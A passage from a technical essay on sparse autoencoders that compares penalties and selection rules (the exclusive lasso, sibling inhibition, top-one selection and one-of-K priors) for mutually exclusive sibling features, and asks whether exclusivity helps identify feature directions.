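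The exclusive lasso can separate an unequal mixture, but it also shrinks the coefficient it keeps. For the mixture of 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat, $\lambda = 2$ is enough to remove cat, but it leaves dog at 0.2. The squared error is then $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, or 62% of the mixture's squared length. This is twice the error from deleting the smaller coefficient and leaving the larger one unshrunk. Someone who uses the exclusive lasso only to decide which sibling is active would do better to refit that sibling's coefficient without the penalty.

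### Groups that do not switch off

Both terms in the shrinkage problem are quadratic, so scaling the inputs scales the solution by the same factor. Inputs of $(0.003, 0.002, 0.0005)$ give $(0.00133, 0.00033, 0)$ at $\lambda = 1$, a thousandth of the earlier result. The l1 penalty would set all three to zero. The exclusive lasso keeps the largest member of a group even if the group contains only faint noise, however large $\lambda$ is.

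The same thing happens when the atoms are not perpendicular. Campbell and Allen derive the conditions that the best code must satisfy. In the notation used here, with $D$ for the matrix whose columns are the atoms and $\|z_g\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute coefficients in atom $i$'s group, they are

$$d_i^\top (x - Dz) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\|z_g\|_1 \quad \text{if } z_i \ne 0, \qquad |d_i^\top (x - Dz)| \le \lambda\,\|z_g\|_1 \quad \text{if } z_i = 0$$

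The vector $x - Dz$ is the *residual*, the part of $x$ that the code does not explain. All active members of a group have inner products of equal magnitude with it, and an inactive member can become active only when its inner product reaches that magnitude. If the whole group is inactive, the right-hand side is zero, so every atom in the group must be exactly perpendicular to the residual, which almost never happens with real data.

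The requirement is slightly looser for SAEs because their coefficients cannot be negative, so a group also stays off if all its inner products are negative. But suppose a thousand groups of three perpendicular siblings are unrelated to the current token, and their inner products are independent noise, equally likely to be positive or negative. All three inner products in a group are negative with probability one in eight, so about 875 groups would still be active.

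This is nearly the opposite of what we want for sibling features. A token about a dog should activate one animal and no vehicle, musical instrument or chemical element, so most groups should be off. Campbell and Allen, however, set out to select at least one variable from every group. The 2015 preprint gives the example of an index fund that must hold at least one stock from each financial sector, where keeping every group active is an advantage.

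The simplest fix is to add an ordinary l1 penalty with weight $\mu$. The shrinkage step then subtracts $\mu$ from every input before the competition starts, and a group with no input above $\mu$ stays off. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the inputs $(3, 2, 0.5)$ give $(1.17, 0.17, 0)$, and the faint group becomes zero. The designer then has two weights to tune. An SAE's encoder does not solve the minimisation exactly, and it can also switch groups off through its offsets. The exclusive lasso encourages this only weakly, because a lone stray activation of 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$.

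### A single group gives back the l1 penalty

In the table above, the exclusive lasso and the l1 penalty give the same result at $\lambda = 2$. Within a single group, the two penalties always rank codes in the same order, because squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers. They therefore have the same *level sets*, the sets of codes with equal penalty, and varying their weights traces out the same path of solutions. An exclusive lasso with weight $\lambda$ gives the same solution as an l1 penalty with weight $\lambda s$. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to an l1 weight of 1.67, and $\lambda = 2$ to an l1 weight of 2. However, the l1 path reaches the all-zero code, at a weight of 3, while the exclusive lasso only approaches it.

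So if all the atoms are in one group, an l1 penalty with a well-chosen weight can do anything the exclusive lasso can for a given activation vector. In the plane example, with "right", "left", "up" and "down" in one group, both penalties rank the axis code and the diagonal code of any one data point in the same order.

The exclusive lasso and the l1 penalty behave differently when several groups share one value of $\lambda$. Suppose the animals have inputs $(3, 2, 0.5)$ and three colours have inputs $(0.3, 0.2, 0.05)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the exclusive lasso subtracts 1.67 from the animals and 0.167 from the colours, leaving two members of each. The l1 penalty subtracts the same amount from all six inputs. To keep the strongest colour, that amount must be below 0.3, which also keeps all three animals. The exclusive lasso therefore adds a separate threshold for each group, set by the group's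 own total, so the thresholds also differ between activation vectors.

Kowalski and Torrésani point out that their solution also solves an l1 problem in which each group's reconstruction error has its own weight, determined by the data. They expect it to work well when noise levels vary between groups. That could help an SAE if some families of siblings are much weaker than others. But this benefit would be just as useful if the features were not exclusive, because it concerns their strength.

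### In what sense the relaxation is tightest

Campbell and Allen call the exclusive lasso the tightest convex relaxation of their selection problem. This result is correct, but it doesn't show that the exclusive lasso is the closest approximation to a strict rule of exclusivity.

A function is *convex* if its value at a weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. Convex problems are easier to solve because any local minimum is also a global one. The rule "at most one active sibling" is not convex, because the average of a pure dog code and a pure cat code has both features active. The standard approach is to replace the rule's penalty with its *convex envelope*, the largest convex function that never exceeds it.

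Obozinski and Bach (2012), in *Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties*, developed a general way to do this for costs that depend both on which coefficients are active and on how large they are. For the exclusive lasso, the first part of the cost is 1 if no group has more than one active member and infinite if any group does. (The empty code costs nothing.) They combined it with a norm of the coefficients, required that doubling the coefficients should double the penalty, and computed the tightest convex lower bound. With the Euclidean norm, the bound is

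$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g \|z_g\|_1^2}$$

Half the square of this is the exclusive lasso. It is the convex envelope of a slightly different cost, which equals half the squared length of the code if no group has more than one active member, and infinity otherwise.

The case of two siblings shows why. Under that cost function, a pure dog code $(1, 0)$ and a pure cat code $(0, 1)$ each have a value of ½, and the mixture $(0.6, 0.4)$ is forbidden. But the mixture is a weighted average of the two pure codes, so any convex function that is at most ½ at both pure codes is also at most ½ at the mixture. The exclusive lasso reaches this maximum, since $\tfrac12(0.6+0.4)^2 = \tfrac12$.

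The argument also shows that a convex penalty that treats dog and cat equally can never be larger for a mixture than for a single sibling with the same total, so the infinite penalty on a second sibling is lost. When the exclusive lasso does remove a sibling, it is because the reconstruction error and the penalty together favour the larger input, as in the shrinkage step.

Kowalski and Torrésani note that penalties of this kind correspond to a prior probability density on the codes, which for the exclusive lasso is proportional to $e^{-\lambda P(z)}$. This density depends on a group only through its total, so $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have the same density. Codes with at most one active sibling have a total probability of zero because they occupy no volume in the space of codes. The zeros come from looking for the single most probable code. Taken literally, then, the exclusive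 lasso's prior does not have exclusivity built in, which bears on the premise that a prior with exclusivity built in settles which directions are right.

Obozinski and Bach also calculate how much of a rule its relaxation preserves. Here it preserves only the largest number of active members in any one group. The original rule forbids two active siblings, but after the relaxation they count as 2, and a single active member counts as 1. The number of groups with an active member does not affect this count before or after the relaxation, which is consistent with the penalty's failure to switch groups off. A milder rule that penalises the largest number of siblings active together has the same relaxation.

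Even the tightest relaxation of a cost can be far from the cost itself. Another of Obozinski and Bach's examples is a cost meant to favour unbroken runs of active coefficients. Its tightest relaxation of this kind is the plain l1 norm, which ignores the order of the coefficients. The exclusive lasso does better, since it at least retains the groups.

Papers differ on which selection rule the exclusive lasso relaxes. Obozinski and Bach relax "at most one per group", but Campbell and Allen's preprint describes their result as a relaxation of "exactly one". The published version uses that phrase for the problem of selecting at least one.

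### Performance with a known dictionary

Campbell and Allen study regression, which predicts a response from a weighted sum of variables. Finding the code of one activation vector has the same form, with the atoms as the variables, the coefficients as the weights, and the $n$ entries of the vector as the observations. This holds only if the atoms are known, because a regression takes its variables as given.

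Their first illustration has 20 observations and 30 variables in five groups, with one true variable in each group. The variables are correlated within and between groups, strongly enough to violate a standard condition for recovering the true ones with the l1 penalty (the lasso, in regression). As the weight of the l1 penalty falls, the first five variables to enter the model come from only three of the groups. The exclusive lasso keeps at least one variable from every group at every penalty weight, and exactly one when the weight is large enough.

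A larger simulation has 100 observations and 100 variables, again in five groups with one true variable each. The table gives the average number of true variables, out of five, that three of the methods found.

| Method | Strong correlation within and between groups | Strong within, medium between | Medium within and between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, tuned to select five variables | 2.54 | 3.24 | 4.40 |
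| Lasso, then the largest coefficient in each group | 3.82 | 4.30 | 4.60 |
| Exclusive lasso | 4.40 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The exclusive lasso did best in every column. But in the first two columns, fitting the lasso and then keeping the largest coefficient in each group gives about two thirds of the same improvement over the lasso. Knowing the groups, and that each contains one true variable, helps a lot whatever the penalty. The size of the remaining advantage is uncertain, because the preprint describes the same set-up but reports 2.18 true variables for the exclusive lasso and 2.16 for the lasso in the most correlated case. The best method there, which found 3.76, used a smaller weight and then kept the largest coefficient in each group.

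Campbell and Allen's application is closer to the sibling problem. A molecule's signature in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum can shift slightly from sample to sample. They built a dictionary of 33 molecules, each in 11 positions, and simulated spectra in which every molecule appeared in exactly one position, so the positions of each molecule were mutually exclusive siblings. The mean squared error of the estimated concentrations was 1.07 for the exclusive lasso and 2.09 for the lasso. Choosing the position of each molecule that had the largest inner product with the spectrum, without any penalty, gave an error of 1.16, but the results varied more than the exclusive lasso's.

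The theory in the paper includes a guarantee of *prediction consistency*, meaning that the predictions approach the correct noise-free values as the number of observations grows. On the observations used for fitting, the expected mean squared error is at most

$$2\,(K+|\mathcal G|)\,M\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of variables, $|\mathcal G|$ the number of groups, $M$ a bound on the entries of the variables, $K$ a bound on the penalty of the true coefficients, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The assumptions are mild. The bounds $M$ and $K$ must hold, and the response must be a weighted sum of the variables plus independent Gaussian noise. The variables may be correlated. The bound for new observations has a second term, which also shrinks as $n$ grows.

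For an activation vector, however, the number of observations $n$ is fixed at the width of the layer. For the 512-neuron layer and 131,072 atoms that Bricken and colleagues used, the square root is about 0.22. If those atoms formed 1,000 groups, the bound would be at least 440 times $M\sigma$, which is too loose to be informative unless the noise is very small. Good predictions also don't guarantee that the right atoms are active. If siblings have similar atoms, a code can use the wrong sibling and still reconstruct the vector well.

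### Finding the right atoms

Guarantees about which atoms are active need stronger assumptions. Campbell and Allen prove that the exclusive lasso selects exactly the true variables with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, under conditions on signal strength and on how closely the wrong variables resemble the true ones. They argue that the method tolerates more correlation than the lasso does. But they assume that every group has exactly one true variable and that some value of $\lambda$ makes the method select exactly one from each. They leave open when such a value exists, so the theorem does not guarantee exclusive selection.

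*Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection* (Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga, 2021) allows several active members per group and also covers recovery of the coefficients' signs. The analysis lets the numbers of variables and groups grow with $n$. Under its assumptions, the probability of recovering every sign correctly, zeros included, is at least $1 - e^{-n^\eta}$ for some positive $\eta$ once $n$ is large enough. With a single group, the main condition becomes the usual one for the l1 penalty, as the equivalence between the two penalties suggests.

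The condition compares two quantities for each group. One is the group's share of the signal,

$$\frac{\|z_g\|_1}{\sqrt{\sum_h \|z_h\|_1^2}}$$

where the sum runs over all groups $h$. The other measures how easily the group's inactive atoms can imitate the active atoms of the whole code. The share must be larger in every group. If 100 groups are equally strong, each has a share of 0.1, so the room for imitation shrinks as groups are added. Gregoratti and colleagues conclude that the number of groups has to grow more slowly than $n$. They also require the active coefficients to be spread fairly evenly over the groups.

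Neither theorem covers the usual case for sibling features. For a token about a dog, nearly every group of siblings should have no active member. Campbell and Allen's theorem assumes that every group has one. Gregoratti and colleagues' condition fails if even one group is inactive, because that group's share is zero and the imitation measure can't be negative. An SAE may also have more groups than its layer has neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement that the number of groups grow more slowly than the number of observations.

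Gregoratti and colleagues claim only a modest benefit from the penalty, even under conditions that suit it. In simulations with 200 variables in ten groups, two of them active in each, a well-tuned exclusive lasso recovered the signs at least as well as the lasso. They had expected no major gain, because the structure is "rather weak and not much more constraining than plain sparsity". Recovery clearly improved only when they gave the algorithm the additional information that the active variables formed unbroken strings across the groups. Since each group had two active members, the simulations tested sparsity within groups rather than strict exclusivity.

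*Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via $\ell_{1,2}$-norm* (Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2014) extended the penalty to overlapping groups. Sibling features would need this if a concept had two parents, for example if "duck" were a child of both "bird" and "food".

All of these guarantees concern the choice of atoms from a given dictionary. An SAE also has to learn the dictionary from the same data, and the theorems provide no basis for choosing one dictionary over another. If two different dictionaries both reconstructed the data and met the conditions, the theorems would apply to both, and the exclusive lasso would find the corresponding code for each.

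## Rules that enforce exclusivity exactly

The exclusive lasso allows mixtures of siblings because it is convex, so a rule that strictly allows at most one sibling must be nonconvex. This makes the best code harder to find, and a search for it can end on the wrong sibling.

### Sibling inhibition

Multiplying out the exclusive lasso gave a ridge penalty plus the products of all pairs of siblings. *Sibling inhibition* keeps only the products. For one group they add up to

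$$\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in g}} |z_i|\,|z_j| = \frac12\Big(\|z_g\|_1^2 - \|z_g\|_2^2\Big)$$

This penalty is zero exactly when at most one member of the group is active. It is not convex, because a pure dog code and a pure cat code both have a penalty of 0 but their average $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a penalty of 0.25.

Take two siblings with perpendicular atoms and inputs $a_1 > a_2 > 0$, and give the product the weight $\gamma$. The best nonnegative code minimises

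$$\frac12(z_1-a_1)^2 + \frac12(z_2-a_2)^2 + \gamma z_1 z_2$$

While both siblings are active, $z_1 = a_1 - \gamma z_2$ and $z_2 = a_2 - \gamma z_1$, so each reduces the other's coefficient by $\gamma$ times its own. The weaker one's coefficient reaches zero once $\gamma$ reaches $a_2/a_1$, and the stronger one then keeps its full input value. With inputs of 3 for dog and 2 for cat, $\gamma = 2/3$ is enough to give the code $(3, 0)$. The exclusive lasso's shrinkage step needed $\lambda = 2$ for the same selection and left dog at 1.

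Too large a weight can trap the search in the worse code. If cat is already active at 2, dog can become active only if its input of 3 exceeds $2\gamma$. For any $\gamma$ above 1.5, the code $(0, 2)$ is therefore a *local minimum*, meaning that no small change improves it. Its squared error is 9, compared with 4 for $(3, 0)$. The safe range here is 0.67 to 1.5, but for inputs of 3 and 2.9 it shrinks to between 0.97 and 1.03. If the inputs are equal, any weight above 1 leaves only one feature active, and which one depends on where the search starts.

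Inhibition that prevents any two siblings from being active together also rules out larger combinations. Hahnloser and Seung (2000), in *Permitted and Forbidden Sets in Symmetric Threshold-Linear Networks*, showed that some sets of units in these networks can be active together at a steady state, while others, called forbidden sets, cannot. They also showed that any set containing a forbidden set is forbidden.

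Gregor, Szlam and LeCun (2011), in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*, gave every pair of atoms its own weight $S_{ij}$, usually with zeros on the diagonal. Apart from an overall factor of 2, they minimise

$$\frac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \frac12\,|z|^\top S\,|z|$$

where $|z|$ lists the absolute coefficients. (The matrix $S$ is symmetric, so the second ½ corrects for counting each pair twice.) They start from a strict rule, a list of pairs that must never be active together, and interpret $S_{ij}$ as the inhibition needed to keep a pair apart. They then fix the weights in advance, although they can also learn them. With fixed weights, a code may break the rule if both atoms are especially important for the reconstruction.

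If we hold an atom's rivals fixed, it has an ordinary l1 penalty with the weight

$$\lambda_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\,|z_j|$$

An atom's threshold is zero when none of its competitors are active and high when they are strongly active. The exclusive lasso also sets a threshold from the group's total, but that total includes the atom's own coefficient, so the penalty shrinks the coefficient even when no other atom in the group is active.

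A lone stray activation therefore incurs no penalty, and sibling inhibition by itself does not switch groups off. Gregor and colleagues note that scaling the input scales the best code by the same factor, which they count as an advantage because the data need no normalising. For sibling features, this is the same drawback as in the exclusive lasso, and adding an l1 penalty fixes it in the same way.

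### The tree version and a test against exhaustive search

Gregor and colleagues built a hierarchy by placing the atoms on a tree. An atom does not inhibit its ancestors or descendants, but atoms on different branches inhibit each other in proportion to the number of links between them. "Animal" and "dog" can then be active together without inhibiting each other, but "dog" and "cat" cannot. Siblings are only two links apart, so they inhibit each other less than any other pair on different branches. The rule also excludes pairs that are not siblings. If "brown" is on another branch of the same tree, it and "dog" inhibit each other even though a dog can be brown, so animals and colours would need separate trees.

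Their test used image patches. A valid code uses a single branch, so they could find the best code for each patch by trying every branch. The average *energy* of these codes, meaning squared error plus penalty, was 20.58. At the strongest inhibition tested, their best method reached 21.67, about 5% more, with almost no penalty left. Atoms on the same branch don't inhibit one another, so a code confined to one branch can fit the patch as well as that branch allows. The extra error probably comes from codes that use the wrong branch.

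At the weakest inhibition, the energy fell to 19.64, lower than the exhaustive search's result, but only because the codes broke the tree rule. The penalty made up about 2 of that total. Gregor and colleagues could not prove that their algorithms reach the minimum, and the test suggests that they sometimes don't.

### Top-one selection

A designer can also impose the rule directly through *top-one selection*, which keeps the largest coefficient in each group and sets the rest to zero. Ordinary neural networks already contain similar competitions. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) discuss two functions, maxout and local winner-take-all, that make small groups of units in a layer compete.

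When a group codes a vector on its own, top-one selection by inner product finds the best possible code. If atom $d_i$ is the only active one, its best coefficient is $a_i = d_i^\top x$ and the squared error is $\|x\|_2^2 - a_i^2$. Choosing the atom with the largest positive inner product therefore minimizes the error, even if the siblings' atoms are not perpendicular. The selected atom keeps its full coefficient. A threshold allows the group to be off. Without one, the rule selects whichever atom best matches the noise when none of the group's features is present.

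Top-one selection is close to *vector quantization*, a compression method that replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list called the codebook. Martinez, Hoos and Little (2014), in *Stacked Quantizers for Compositional Vector Compression*, write the choice of entry as a code with exactly one nonzero element, equal to 1. If all codebook entries have the same length, the nearest one also has the largest inner product with the vector, so both methods pick the same entry. Top-one selection then scales that entry to fit the vector, while vector quantization uses it unchanged.

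Any rule that selects a single winner makes the code change abruptly when the winner changes. For example, top-one selection maps $(3, 2.99)$ to $(3, 0)$ and $(2.99, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$. At an ambiguous pronoun, a tiny change in context could switch the active feature from "dog" to "cat".

### Siblings that never win

Top-one selection also prevents a latent from learning from tokens where it loses. The gradient of the squared error with respect to an atom is $-2z_i(x - \hat{x})$, which is zero whenever $z_i$ is zero. A loser's encoder weights get no gradient either, since a small change in them leaves its coefficient at zero. If a cat latent has a value of 2 on a token where dog has a value of 3, it learns nothing from that token, although it would in an ordinary SAE.

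An early lead can therefore become permanent. Suppose the atom meant for dog starts slightly closer than its sibling to both dog tokens and cat tokens. It wins on both, moves towards their average and probably keeps winning. The group ends up with one atom for "dog or cat" and one that never activates, so the code is perfectly exclusive but doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

In vector quantization, this problem is called *codebook collapse*. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes it as longstanding and worst for large codebooks. Some entries may have no data nearest to them from the start. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) explains that these entries stay where they are whether training uses gradients or moves each entry to the average of the data assigned to it.

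*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) identifies drift as another cause. While an entry goes unselected, the encoder keeps changing, and the vectors it produces can move too far from the entry for it to be selected. An SAE's activation vectors don't drift, because the network that produces them is frozen. But the part of each vector that the other groups leave unexplained changes as those groups' atoms are trained, so a group of siblings could have a similar problem.

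Sibling groups are small, which should help keep every entry in use but may not be enough. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on images of faces, one standard method with 64-dimensional entries used 66% of a codebook of 64 and only 3% of a codebook of 1,024. A modified method that also pulls unselected entries towards the current vector, the closest ones most strongly, used the whole codebook at both sizes. Full use does not guarantee useful entries. Another existing method also used all 64, but its reconstructions were far worse than those of the method that used 66% (159 against 24, where lower is better).

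SAEs lose latents in the same way when selection runs over the whole dictionary. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), 29.4% of 9,216 latents never fired when the SAE kept the 64 largest, compared with 4.1% when it kept 256. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed. It cut the 29.4% to 0.4%. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 61% to 83% of a standard SAE's latents died without such a loss at three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, and almost none died with it.

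The remedy may work for siblings, but less directly. If dog and cat have perpendicular directions of equal length and share one atom halfway between them, that atom's reconstruction error on a cat token points along cat minus dog. A revived latent would first learn this difference. The difference fits cat tokens exactly as well as the shared atom does, so the revived latent could start to win some of them and then move towards cat.

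### Choosing for many groups at once

An activation vector usually contains features from several groups, and then the winners can't always be chosen one group at a time. Suppose the atoms for dog and cat have an inner product of 0.6, those for dog and brown 0.5, and those for cat and brown 0. A vector that is exactly cat plus brown has an inner product of 1 with cat but $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$ with dog. Top-one selection by inner product picks the dog. If we subtract brown first, it picks the cat. (An SAE's encoder has its own weights, so it can partly learn to correct for such overlaps.)

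Martinez and colleagues explain that finding the best combination is NP-hard unless every group occupies its own perpendicular subspace, in which case each group's choice can be made independently. NP-hard means that no known method is fast in every case. One practical compromise is *beam search*, which builds the code step by step while keeping several promising candidates. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (2024) uses it to compress the weights of language models.

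Martinez and colleagues instead choose greedily, picking the best entry from the first codebook, subtracting it, and coding the remainder with the next codebook. This was at least as accurate as an earlier beam search method and several orders of magnitude faster. It works because they train the codebooks to run from coarse to fine. They found that the update that best fits the data for fixed codes tended to destroy this order. The selection method can thus shape the dictionary, which complicates reading a network's own directions from the result.

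Enforcing "at most one per group" is also NP-hard for nonnegative codes with a known dictionary, as Esser, Lou and Xin (2013) note in *A Method for Finding Structured Sparse Solutions to Non-negative Least Squares Problems*. They estimated the amounts of three gases from the light the gases absorb, when the wavelength scale of each gas's reference spectrum might be slightly off. Their dictionary held 441 shifted and stretched copies of each spectrum, and at most one copy per gas could be right. One of their substitutes for the strict rule was the penalty $\|z_g\|_1 - \|z_g\|_2$. Sibling inhibition is this penalty multiplied by half the sum of the two norms.

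When Esser and colleagues added a smooth background to the simulated data, this penalty found the right copy for two of the gases and the wrong one for the faintest. A method that imposed the strict rule directly gave the same result, but took over ten minutes instead of about one. They also ran into the trade-off from the two-sibling calculation. Too small a weight can let several copies survive, and too large a weight can trap the search in a bad local minimum. Raising the weight gradually worked well in practice.

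### A one-of-K prior

Instead of forcing a choice, one can calculate how probable each sibling is. Suppose exactly one of $K$ siblings is present, each is equally likely beforehand, and the atoms are perpendicular. The inner product $y_i$ is a known amplitude $a$ for the sibling that is present and 0 for the others, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $s$. If sibling $k$ is the one present, the probability density of the inputs is proportional to

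$$e^{-(y_k-a)^2/2s}\prod_{j\neq k} e^{-y_j^2/2s} \;=\; e^{a y_k/s}\; e^{-a^2/2s}\prod_j e^{-y_j^2/2s}$$

Only the first factor on the right depends on $k$, so the others cancel when we apply Bayes' theorem:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a y_k/s}}{\sum_j e^{a y_j/s}}$$

This function is the *softmax* of $a y/s$. The posterior mean, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error, is $a\,p_k$ for each sibling $k$.

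For example, let the inputs for dog, cat and horse be $y = (0.9, 0.6, 0.1)$, with $a = 1$ and $s = 0.25$. The exponents are 3.6, 2.4 and 0.4, and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03.

For most tokens the correct answer is "none of these", which the formula does not allow. If all three inputs are zero, each animal still gets a probability of one third. When "none" is added as a fourth option, the factor $e^{-a^2/2s}$ no longer cancels, because it applies to the siblings but not to "none". With equal prior weights, the relative weights are $e^{1.6}$, $e^{0.4}$, $e^{-1.6}$ and 1, which give probabilities of 0.65 for dog, 0.20 for cat, 0.03 for horse and 0.13 for "none". If all inputs are zero, "none" now gets 0.71.

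Equal weights still overstate how often the animals occur. If each animal occurs on one token in a thousand, the same inputs of $(0.9, 0.6, 0.1)$ give "none" a probability above 99%. A prior that reflects how rare a group's members are can therefore keep the group off.

Unlike the exclusive lasso's prior, this prior builds in exclusivity, since it gives zero probability to a dog and a cat together. Its posterior mean still has a nonzero coefficient for every sibling, because it averages over the exclusive possibilities and so reflects uncertainty between them, much like the belief states represented in small transformers. An exclusive code requires taking the most probable option instead, which, with equal prior weights, is top-one selection with a threshold of $a/2$.

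The exact calculation also becomes intractable with many overlapping groups. In *Factorial Learning and the EM Algorithm*, Ghahramani (1994) studied a model that combines one choice from each of several groups, and approximated the calculation using either random sampling or a *mean-field* method that treats the groups as independent. The formula also assumes a known amplitude, but features in a network vary in strength.

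### Sparse superposition codes

*Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (Barron and Joseph, 2010) describes *sparse superposition codes*, a communication scheme in which exclusivity holds by design. A sender and a receiver share a dictionary of random vectors, divided into sections. The sender picks one vector from each section and transmits the sum. With 1,024 vectors in a section, each choice carries 10 bits. The receiver gets the sum plus noise and must work out which vectors the sender picked.

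Barron and Joseph proved that least squares, restricted to one vector per section, identifies all but a negligible fraction of the choices at any rate below the channel's capacity, the theoretical limit. They did not consider how much computation this takes. They also considered a convex relaxation that lets the coefficients in a section be any nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, then picks the largest. In their preliminary analysis, this relaxation worked only up to a lower rate when all sections had equal power, so the strict rule can recover choices that a convex substitute misses.

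*Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding* (Rush, Greig and Venkataramanan, 2015) gives a practical decoder. The decoder starts with all coefficients at zero. In each round, it compares the received signal with its current estimate and applies the softmax formula within each section. This improves the estimate, which lowers the effective noise for the next round. Sections with more power settle first, which makes the weaker ones easier to resolve. At the end, the decoder keeps the largest coefficient in each section.

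Rush and colleagues proved that the probability of error goes to zero at every rate below capacity as the codes grow. In one simulation, the decoder had to choose one vector from each of 512 sections of 1,024, a dictionary of over 524,000 vectors. The rate they used implies a signal of roughly 3,660 numbers. Most of the 100 runs had no errors, and more than 95 had fewer than five wrong sections.

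These proportions resemble those of a large SAE, but the problem is much easier because it meets conditions that the designer of an SAE can't count on. The receiver is given the dictionary and the size of every coefficient, each section has exactly one active member, and random vectors of this length are nearly perpendicular.

### The rules compared

The table assumes that the weight of sibling inhibition is high enough to leave one winner.

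| Rule | Convex? | Active members per group | Can a group be off? | Are ties broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive lasso | Yes | At least one, often several | Only with an added l1 penalty or an offset | No, equal siblings share |
| Sibling inhibition | No | At most one | Only with an added l1 penalty or an offset | Yes, arbitrarily |
| Top-one selection | No | At most one | Yes, with a threshold | Yes, arbitrarily |
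| One-of-K prior, most probable option | No | Exactly one, or at most one with a "none" option | Only with a "none" option | Yes, arbitrarily |
| One-of-K prior, posterior mean | No | All, to different degrees | Never exactly, but "none" can bring it close to zero | No, equal siblings share |

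## Whether exclusivity identifies sibling directions

The rules above take the dictionary as given. The fourth premise of the argument from exclusivity is that exclusivity helps an SAE find that dictionary.

Exclusivity can be a property of the data, meaning that dog and cat never fire together whatever penalty the SAE has, or a term in the objective, such as the exclusive lasso. Such a penalty helps identify sibling directions only if it finds directions that an ordinary penalty would miss on the same data. The parent's direction is a separate problem, so this section assumes for now that each sibling has its own direction and "animal" has none. Calculations without a named source are original and short enough to check by hand.

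### Turning two atoms by 45 degrees

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and a token contains only the first, at strength 1. The token's code is $(1, 0)$. If we rotate both atoms by 45 degrees within their plane, the code becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the reconstruction stays the same. The table gives the penalty before and after.

| Penalty | Original code | Rotated code, both features in one group | Rotated code, each feature in its own group |
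|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Group lasso | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Exclusive lasso | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If dog and cat are features in the same group, rotating their directions raises both the l1 penalty and the exclusive lasso penalty. The group lasso penalty is the same at every angle, as in the plane example. When coefficients can have either sign, the group lasso therefore cannot identify the directions inside a group on any data set, and at best finds the space that the group spans.

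An SAE's coefficients are nonnegative, which rules out this rotation because a cat token would need a negative coefficient. But the group lasso can still favour the wrong atoms when the siblings are not perpendicular. Suppose dog and cat are 60 degrees apart. Atoms about 74 degrees apart can rebuild either one with coefficients of 0.96 and 0.13, which lowers the group lasso penalty from 1 to 0.97. The l1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.09, and the exclusive lasso penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.59.

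The last column shows a case where the exclusive lasso fails to identify directions. For features that each form a group of one, it is a ridge penalty, equal to half the squared length of the code, and rotation doesn't change it.

This matters for the example of four features in a plane, where "right" and "left" exclude one another and so do "up" and "down". Let each opposite pair of atoms form a group. The exclusive lasso penalty of the axis code for the point $(a, b)$ is $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$. The diagonal atoms also form two opposite pairs, and no point needs both members of a pair, so the diagonal code has the penalty

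$$\frac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 + \frac12\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 = \frac12(a^2+b^2)$$

The two dictionaries tie at every data point. Stricter rules don't distinguish them either, because sibling inhibition is zero for both codes and top-one selection leaves both unchanged. The directions are therefore undetermined even though the features are perfectly exclusive, the groups have the right form and the rule holds exactly. So the fourth premise is false as a general claim. At most, exclusivity determines the directions under further conditions.

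### A single group of exclusive siblings

When there is only one group and at most one sibling is active, plain l1 is enough. Every activation vector $x$ is then a multiple of one sibling's direction, so the l1 penalty of its true code equals its length. For any other code that reconstructs $x$ exactly from atoms of length one, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x\|_2 = \Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|_2 \le \sum_i |z_i|$$

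No dictionary can have a lower penalty than the true one on any token, and a dictionary ties with it only if it has an atom along every sibling's direction. If no two siblings lie on the same line, a tied dictionary with just one atom per sibling must be the true one. The angles between the siblings do not matter, and there can be more siblings than dimensions. The exclusive lasso does equally well here because, for one group, it ranks codes in the same order as l1.

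This argument fails when there is a second group. If a token contains dog and brown, both at strength 1 and perpendicular, the l1 penalty is 2. A single atom for "brown dog" would have a penalty of only 1.41, the length of $x$, which creates the incentive to merge common pairs that Till pointed out. The exclusive lasso removes this incentive if dog and brown are in separate groups, because their penalty is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 = 1$, the same as for a merged atom with coefficient 1.41.

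Unlike the l1 penalty, the exclusive lasso penalty falls when a feature's activation is split across groups. If the dictionary has a copy of the dog atom in each of two groups, splitting a dog activation of strength 1 equally between them lowers the exclusive lasso penalty from 0.5 to 0.25, while the l1 penalty stays at 1. So an SAE with spare atoms could lower its loss by copying common features into several groups, without violating exclusivity within any group.

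### Mixing a little of one feature into another

To see how siblings fare when other features are present too, we can test whether a small change to the atoms lowers the l1 penalty. Let the dictionary be *orthonormal*, meaning that its atoms are perpendicular and have length one. Mix a small amount $t$ of feature $j$'s coefficient into feature $i$'s, and adjust atom $j$ to compensate:

$$z_i \to z_i + t z_j, \qquad d_j \to d_j - t d_i$$

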